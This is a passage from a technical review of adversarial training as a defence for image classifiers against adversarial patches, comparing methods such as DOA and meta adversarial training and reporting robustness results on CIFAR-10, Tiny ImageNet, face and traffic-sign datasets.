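$$\min_w \Big\{ \mathbb{E}\big[\max_{m,\delta}\, L\big(f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot\delta;\, w),\, y\big)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[L(f(x;w),\, y)\big] \Big\}$$

$x$ is an image, $y$ its true label, $w$ the network's weights and $L$ the cross-entropy loss. The patch's pixels are $\delta$, and the mask $m$ is 1 where the patch lies and 0 elsewhere. The inner maximum represents an attacker who picks the pixels and position that raise the loss most. The outer minimum represents training, which adjusts the weights to keep the loss low under that attack. The second term is the ordinary training loss on clean images.

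Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so the training loop approximates it. In each batch, half the images stay clean. For each of the others, the loop starts from a patch of random pixels and changes it in 25 small steps, each meant to raise the network's loss on that image. The network then takes one ordinary training step on the whole batch. Because its weights have changed, the old patches may no longer be the most harmful, so the next batch gets new ones. Each patched image requires 25 extra forward and backward passes through the network.

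### Which patches to train on

*Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2019) proposes a defence against occlusion attacks (DOA). The method first slides a plain grey rectangle over the image to find where it raises the loss most, and then optimises the pixels inside the rectangle at that position. This saves time, but an optimised rectangle might raise the loss more somewhere else.

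Rao and colleagues adjust the patch's position along with its pixels. At each step, they test shifting the patch two pixels up, down, left or right, and keep the shift that raises the loss most. They keep patches out of the central 10 by 10 pixels of each 32 by 32 image so that a patch cannot hide the object. *Generative Dynamic Patch Attack* (Li and Ji, 2021) trains a generator to produce both the patch's pattern and its position for each image.

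All these methods fit a patch to a single image, whereas the toaster sticker works on many. Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021), in *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches*, therefore put the maximum outside the average:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_\xi\ \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,\, F(x,\xi,r),\, y)\big]$$

The weights are now $\theta$, and $F$ pastes the patch $\xi$ into image $x$ at a random position $r$. A single universal patch has to do as much damage as possible on average over all images. In principle, training against image-specific patches already covers this case, because a patch chosen freely for each image can do at least as much damage as a shared one. In practice, a good universal patch takes thousands of steps to make, too many to repeat after every change to the weights.

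Metzen and colleagues' solution is to store 1,000 patches and improve them throughout training. Each stored patch $\Xi$ has its own target class. For each image, the software draws five stored patches, picks the most harmful one, and improves it in five steps to get $\xi$. The network trains on the result, and the stored patch moves a quarter of the way towards it:

$$\Xi \leftarrow 0.75\,\Xi + 0.25\,\xi$$

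The weights change only slightly at each update, so the patch from the previous update is a good starting point for the next one. Starting from it, five steps achieve what would otherwise take far more.

### What random squares teach a network

Rao and colleagues trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 with patches of 8 by 8 pixels, which cover 6.25% of the image. As a control, they trained one network on squares filled with random pixels. The table gives robust error, the share of test images that the network misclassifies when an attacker places a patch at a random position and optimises it for the stated number of steps. The attacker gets three attempts per image.

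| Training | Error without patch | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 9.7% | 96.9% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Random squares | 9.1% | 54.7% | 93.8% | 97.5% |
| Optimised patches, fixed position | 10.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% | 73.9% |
| Optimised patches, random position | 9.1% | 16.4% | 18.1% | 57.2% |

The network trained on random squares had learned to classify images without the pixels that hard-edged squares covered in the same border area, but its training included no content chosen to mislead it. Its error under a 100-step attack was still 93.8%, against 18.1% for the network trained on optimised patches, so nearly all of the protection comes from the optimised content.

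The random-square control is also evidence that patches don't work mainly by hiding pixels. If they did, training on random squares should have helped much more. It did help more on traffic signs, where it lowered error against random-position patches from 95.4% to 69.2%, but training on optimised patches lowered it to 11.3%.

Networks trained against patches at one position keep part of their protection elsewhere. Under a 50-step attack, the network trained on fixed-position patches had an error of 12.7% at the trained position and 35.3% at random ones. Under a much stronger attack on traffic signs, the corresponding errors were 3.0% and 85.6%. However, the fixed position was a poor place to attack signs. Even the normally trained network had an error of only 12.5% there, so a network could learn little from training on patches at that position.

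### Longer attacks find more patches

The 18.1% error understates how vulnerable the network still is to patches. The network was trained against 25-step patches, and its error hardly changed between 10 and 100 steps, but it rose to 37.9% at 500 steps and 57.2% at 1,000. Giving the 100-step attack thirty tries instead of three also raised the error, to 33.0%. Patches that fool this network exist for more than half of the test images, and training mainly made them harder to find.

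Rao and colleagues found that optimising the patch's position during training reduced the error. Under the strongest attack, which also moved the patch and had 33 attempts, the error was 63.3% for the network trained on random positions and 45.1% for the one trained on fully optimised positions. Optimising the pixels for longer helped more. Training on random-position patches made in 50 steps instead of 25 reduced the error under the same attack to 35.7%. On traffic signs, however, position search helped more than the extra steps, and the network trained with a version of the search that needed less computation had the lowest error, at 10.4%.

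Universal patches were much easier to resist. A universal patch for one target class produced an error of 74.8% on the normal network and 9.1% on the network trained with fully optimised positions, whose clean error was 8.8%.

### When training fails against universal patches

Metzen and colleagues got a very different result on Tiny ImageNet, which has 64 by 64 pixel images in 200 classes. They used universal patches covering about 14% of the image and tried many attack settings on each network. The columns give accuracy under attacks that start from random noise, attacks that start from a piece of a photograph, and attacks restricted to smooth patterns. The last column gives the lowest accuracy across all their attacks, including one that reuses patches from earlier in training.

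| Training | No patch | From noise | From photographs | Smooth | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 55% | 3% | 3% | 7% | 2% |
| New patch for each image | 57% | 6% | 7% | 12% | 6% |
| One shared patch, updated continually | 49% | 41% | 9% | 15% | 9% |
| 1,000 stored patches, started from noise | 58% | 56% | 32% | 26% | 23% |
| 1,000 stored patches, started from photographs | 59% | 56% | 55% | 53% | 53% |

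The second row seems to contradict Rao and colleagues, whose training on image-specific patches gave nearly complete protection against a universal one. This could be because Metzen and colleagues' patches were more than twice as large relative to the image, could cover the object, and were optimised for only five steps during training. Their attack may also have been more thorough. They found that only a few attack settings seriously damaged the networks in the second row, so a less thorough search would have made those networks look robust. Rao and colleagues describe no comparable search, so their 9.1% may be optimistic.

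A network can also appear robust because its gradients mislead the attacker. Metzen and colleagues checked for this with a random search that uses no gradients. Their best network kept 56.9% accuracy, compared with 4.8% for the normal one, so its robustness does not come from misleading gradients.

### Clean accuracy and cost

*Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks*, the 2022 survey cited earlier, argues that plain adversarial training is infeasible for patches, because there are too many possible positions, and that it lowers clean accuracy. The results above contradict the second claim. On CIFAR-10, clean error was 8.7% to 8.8% after patch training with optimised positions and 9.7% after normal training. On Tiny ImageNet, the best patch-trained network was four points more accurate on clean images than the normally trained one. Both groups think the patches act as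 a regulariser, which discourages a network from memorising its training images.

Training against patches can lower accuracy on clean images. When Wu and colleagues trained networks on traffic signs, the most robust one resisted stickers on 90.5% of stop signs, compared with 25% for the normal network, but its clean accuracy on all signs was 92.51%, down from 98.69%.

The survey's point about the amount of computation is better founded. Metzen and colleagues' training took about two days on one graphics processor, compared with 11 hours for normal training. ImageNet has about 13 times as many training images as their dataset, and at the usual size each has about 12 times as many pixels. If training time grows in proportion, the same procedure would take roughly 300 days on that processor. A laboratory could spread the work over many processors, so it would be expensive but possible. Yu and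 colleagues wrote in 2021 that no one had yet shown the approach to be feasible on ImageNet, and they tested DOA only on CIFAR-10.

A trained generator can reduce the computation needed for training against patches, because it produces them without a new optimisation for each image. In *Vax-a-Net* (2020), Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse trained such a generator alongside the classifier. They then printed a patch designed to make a VGG network output the ImageNet class "potpie". The undefended network output "potpie" 84 times and the correct class 9 times, while the defended one output "potpie" 5 times and the correct class 71 times. The defence also resisted digital patches made against either the original or the defended network.

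### Patches unlike those in training

Wu and colleagues tested whether training on rectangles protects against other attacks. They used a VGG-type network that recognises ten people's faces, and trained it on rectangles covering about 10% of the image. The table gives the accuracy of this network, and of one trained on faint changes to the whole image, against universal patches of different sizes.

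| Training | No patch | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 99.30% | 80.69% | 41.21% | 19.41% | 9.76% |
| Faint whole-image changes | 94.15% | 48.26% | 34.38% | 28.85% | 23.54% |
| DOA | 99.30% | 98.72% | 97.83% | 97.18% | 81.24% |

Protection extended to patches about twice as large as those used in training, but fell to 24.19% when the patch covered a quarter of the image. The network also resisted adversarial patterns shaped like spectacle frames, triangles and a heart, so training with rectangular patches does not teach it to look for rectangles.

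Training on a fixed set of patches gives much less protection. In *IPG*, Lee, Na and colleagues (2025) made 50 patches that hide objects from the detector YOLOv5 and added them to its training images, without updating them as the detector learned. The patches' success rate fell from 62.1% to 16.2%, but new patches made against the trained detector had a success rate of 58.8%, almost as high as before training. In a test with random noise, which they treat as a measure of resistance to ordinary occlusion, the rate fell from 52.5% to 17.8% and stayed there. The detector had learned to handle occlusion and the 50 training patches, but it had gained little protection against an attacker who makes new patches in response.

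Lee and colleagues' trained detector had an average precision of 0.755 on images with familiar patches but only 0.468 on clean images, so the two tests can't be directly comparable.

Real photographs also contain noise, which may help a patch. Kumar and Agarwal added Gaussian noise to images carrying ready-made patches, and the share of images that ResNet-18 assigned to the attacker's class rose from 46.11% to 78.31%. That network had not been trained against patches. Wu, Rao, Metzen and their respective colleagues did train networks against patches, but did not test them on patched images with added noise.

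### What might change inside the network

A network could become robust to patches in at least three ways. It could learn to cap what any one region contributes, much as feature norm clipping does. It could learn to disregard the textures that patches tend to have. Or it could learn to draw on more of the scene, so that a patch has more evidence to outweigh. These changes would leave different traces:

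| Possible change | Feature vectors under a newly made patch | Patches with an unfamiliar texture | Evidence from the rest of the scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cap on each region | Stay short | Work no better than familiar ones | About the same |
| Disregard for patch-like texture | Short only if the texture is familiar | Work much better than familiar ones | About the same |
| Wider use of the scene | Can still be long | Work no better than familiar ones | Stronger or more widespread |

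The best evidence about a cap comes from Yu and colleagues, who combined DOA with clipping in a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10. They made universal patches against each finished network, using Brown and colleagues' method:

| Defence | Accuracy without patch | Accuracy with patch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 28.1% |
| DOA | 93.4% | 46.9% |
| Feature norm clipping | 92.7% | 54.7% |
| Both | 91.9% | 68.0% |

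Clipping the feature vectors added 21 points to the DOA-trained network, nearly as much as the 27 points it added to the undefended network. If DOA training had already kept the vectors short, clipping should have added little, so the training seems to leave much of the weakness that clipping repairs. This evidence is indirect, because clipping can also hamper the attacker's optimisation, and DOA may have shortened the vectors somewhat.

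The network's training may also have been weak. Yu and colleagues attribute DOA's modest result to the difference between its simulated attack and a real one. Rao and colleagues' network kept 90.9% accuracy against a universal patch, although their undefended network did slightly worse than Yu and colleagues'. A more thoroughly trained network might have gained less from clipping.

Metzen and colleagues' results show that a network can learn to disregard particular textures. The network trained on one shared patch kept 41% accuracy against patches that started from noise but only 9% against those that started from photographs. Training with 1,000 stored patches that started from noise gave 56% accuracy against similar patches and 26% against smooth ones. If training had capped the influence of every region, accuracy would not depend so strongly on the kind of pattern. Lee and colleagues'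 detector fits the same explanation, since it resisted familiar patches but not new ones.

Training on a wider range of patches removed most of this gap. The network whose stored patches started from photographs did about equally well against all the attacks in the table. The strongest universal patches against the other networks often resembled their target class, such as a ladybird or an orange, but those against this network resembled nothing recognisable. Patches made for the other networks did not fool it. So it had learned something more general than a list of bad textures, perhaps a partial cap, wider use of the scene, or a very broad representation of what a patch looks like.

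Rao and colleagues suggest that training on patched images preserves clean accuracy because these images are so different from clean ones that learning from them does not disturb how the network handles ordinary photographs. This slightly favors the idea that the network treats patch-like regions separately, since a strict cap would affect ordinary objects too. That effect would probably be small, however, because clipping reduces clean accuracy only a little.

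There is less evidence on whether patch training makes a network use more of the scene. The random-square control shows that practice with missing pixels is not enough, but it is a weak test of this idea because Rao and colleagues' squares never covered the centre of the image, so the network could rely on it throughout training. Saxena and colleagues' traffic-sign networks did learn to use other parts of a sign, but they trained with masks that hid the middle.

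Rao and colleagues also provide the most direct before-and-after comparison by mapping where patches succeed. They ran a 10-step attack 1,000 times on sample images, let the patch move, and recorded its final position. On the normal network and the one trained on random squares, nearly every permitted position could produce an error. On the patch-trained networks, patches clustered in a few places and often failed even there. In the example for the network trained with fully optimised positions, all 1,000 attempts failed. The vulnerable area had shrunk, at least for a short attack, but any of the three possible changes would shrink it.

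These papers lack the measurements that could show whether patch training caps the length of feature vectors or teaches the network to discount the texture of the patches it saw. None of the papers by Wu, Rao and Metzen and their colleagues reports attribution maps, feature norms or effective receptive fields for a network before and after patch training. Yu and colleagues measured feature norms with and without clipping, but their main paper gives none for the DOA-trained network. Rao and colleagues have released their code, so anyone could retrain their networks and measure the feature vectors under an old patch and a newly made one. Short vectors under both patches would point to a cap, while short vectors under only the old patch would point to texture.

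### Training on faint changes to the whole image

Adversarial training usually means training on images in which every pixel has changed slightly. Researchers have studied its internal effects in more detail than those of patch training, but it is a poor substitute for patch training. In Wu and colleagues' face test, it lowered accuracy against 5% patches from 80.69% to 48.26%, although it helped on traffic signs. Kimhi and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained this way on ImageNet. A ready-made "plate" patch, placed at random positions, changed 36% of the network's correct predictions, compared with 39% for a normal ResNet-50. A "typewriter keyboard" patch changed 21%, compared with 33%. These are mild tests, since Pintor and colleagues point out that ready-made patches measure robustness only approximately and that attacking the network directly is more accurate.

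Patch training doesn't reliably protect against faint changes. When Wu and colleagues changed each pixel of the face images by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255, the normal network's accuracy was 1.7%, and networks trained with DOA scored between 0.4% and 3.4%. But on traffic signs, DOA raised accuracy from about 62% to between 77% and 80%.

*Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang and Zhu, 2019) compared normal networks with networks trained adversarially on faint image changes. SmoothGrad maps of the adversarially trained networks were sparser and followed the outlines of objects, and these networks depended less on fine detail. When Zhang and Zhu removed the fine detail from photographs that each network had classified correctly, a normal ResNet-18 still recognised 15.8% of them and an adversarially trained one 71.1%. A normally trained control network with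 lower accuracy on unaltered images recognised 14.5%.

This kind of training makes a network rely less on texture, but networks trained in the same general way remain vulnerable to patches. This suggests that fine texture isn't the main source of the weakness, although the experiments used different networks. It is also consistent with Metzen and colleagues' finding that smooth patches can work well.

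Zhang and Zhu did not train a network on patches, so their maps don't show what patch training does. They also examined a network trained against attacks that bend an image instead of changing its pixel values, and its maps were close to a normal network's on their summary measure. They warn that the internal effects of adversarial training may depend heavily on the type of attack.
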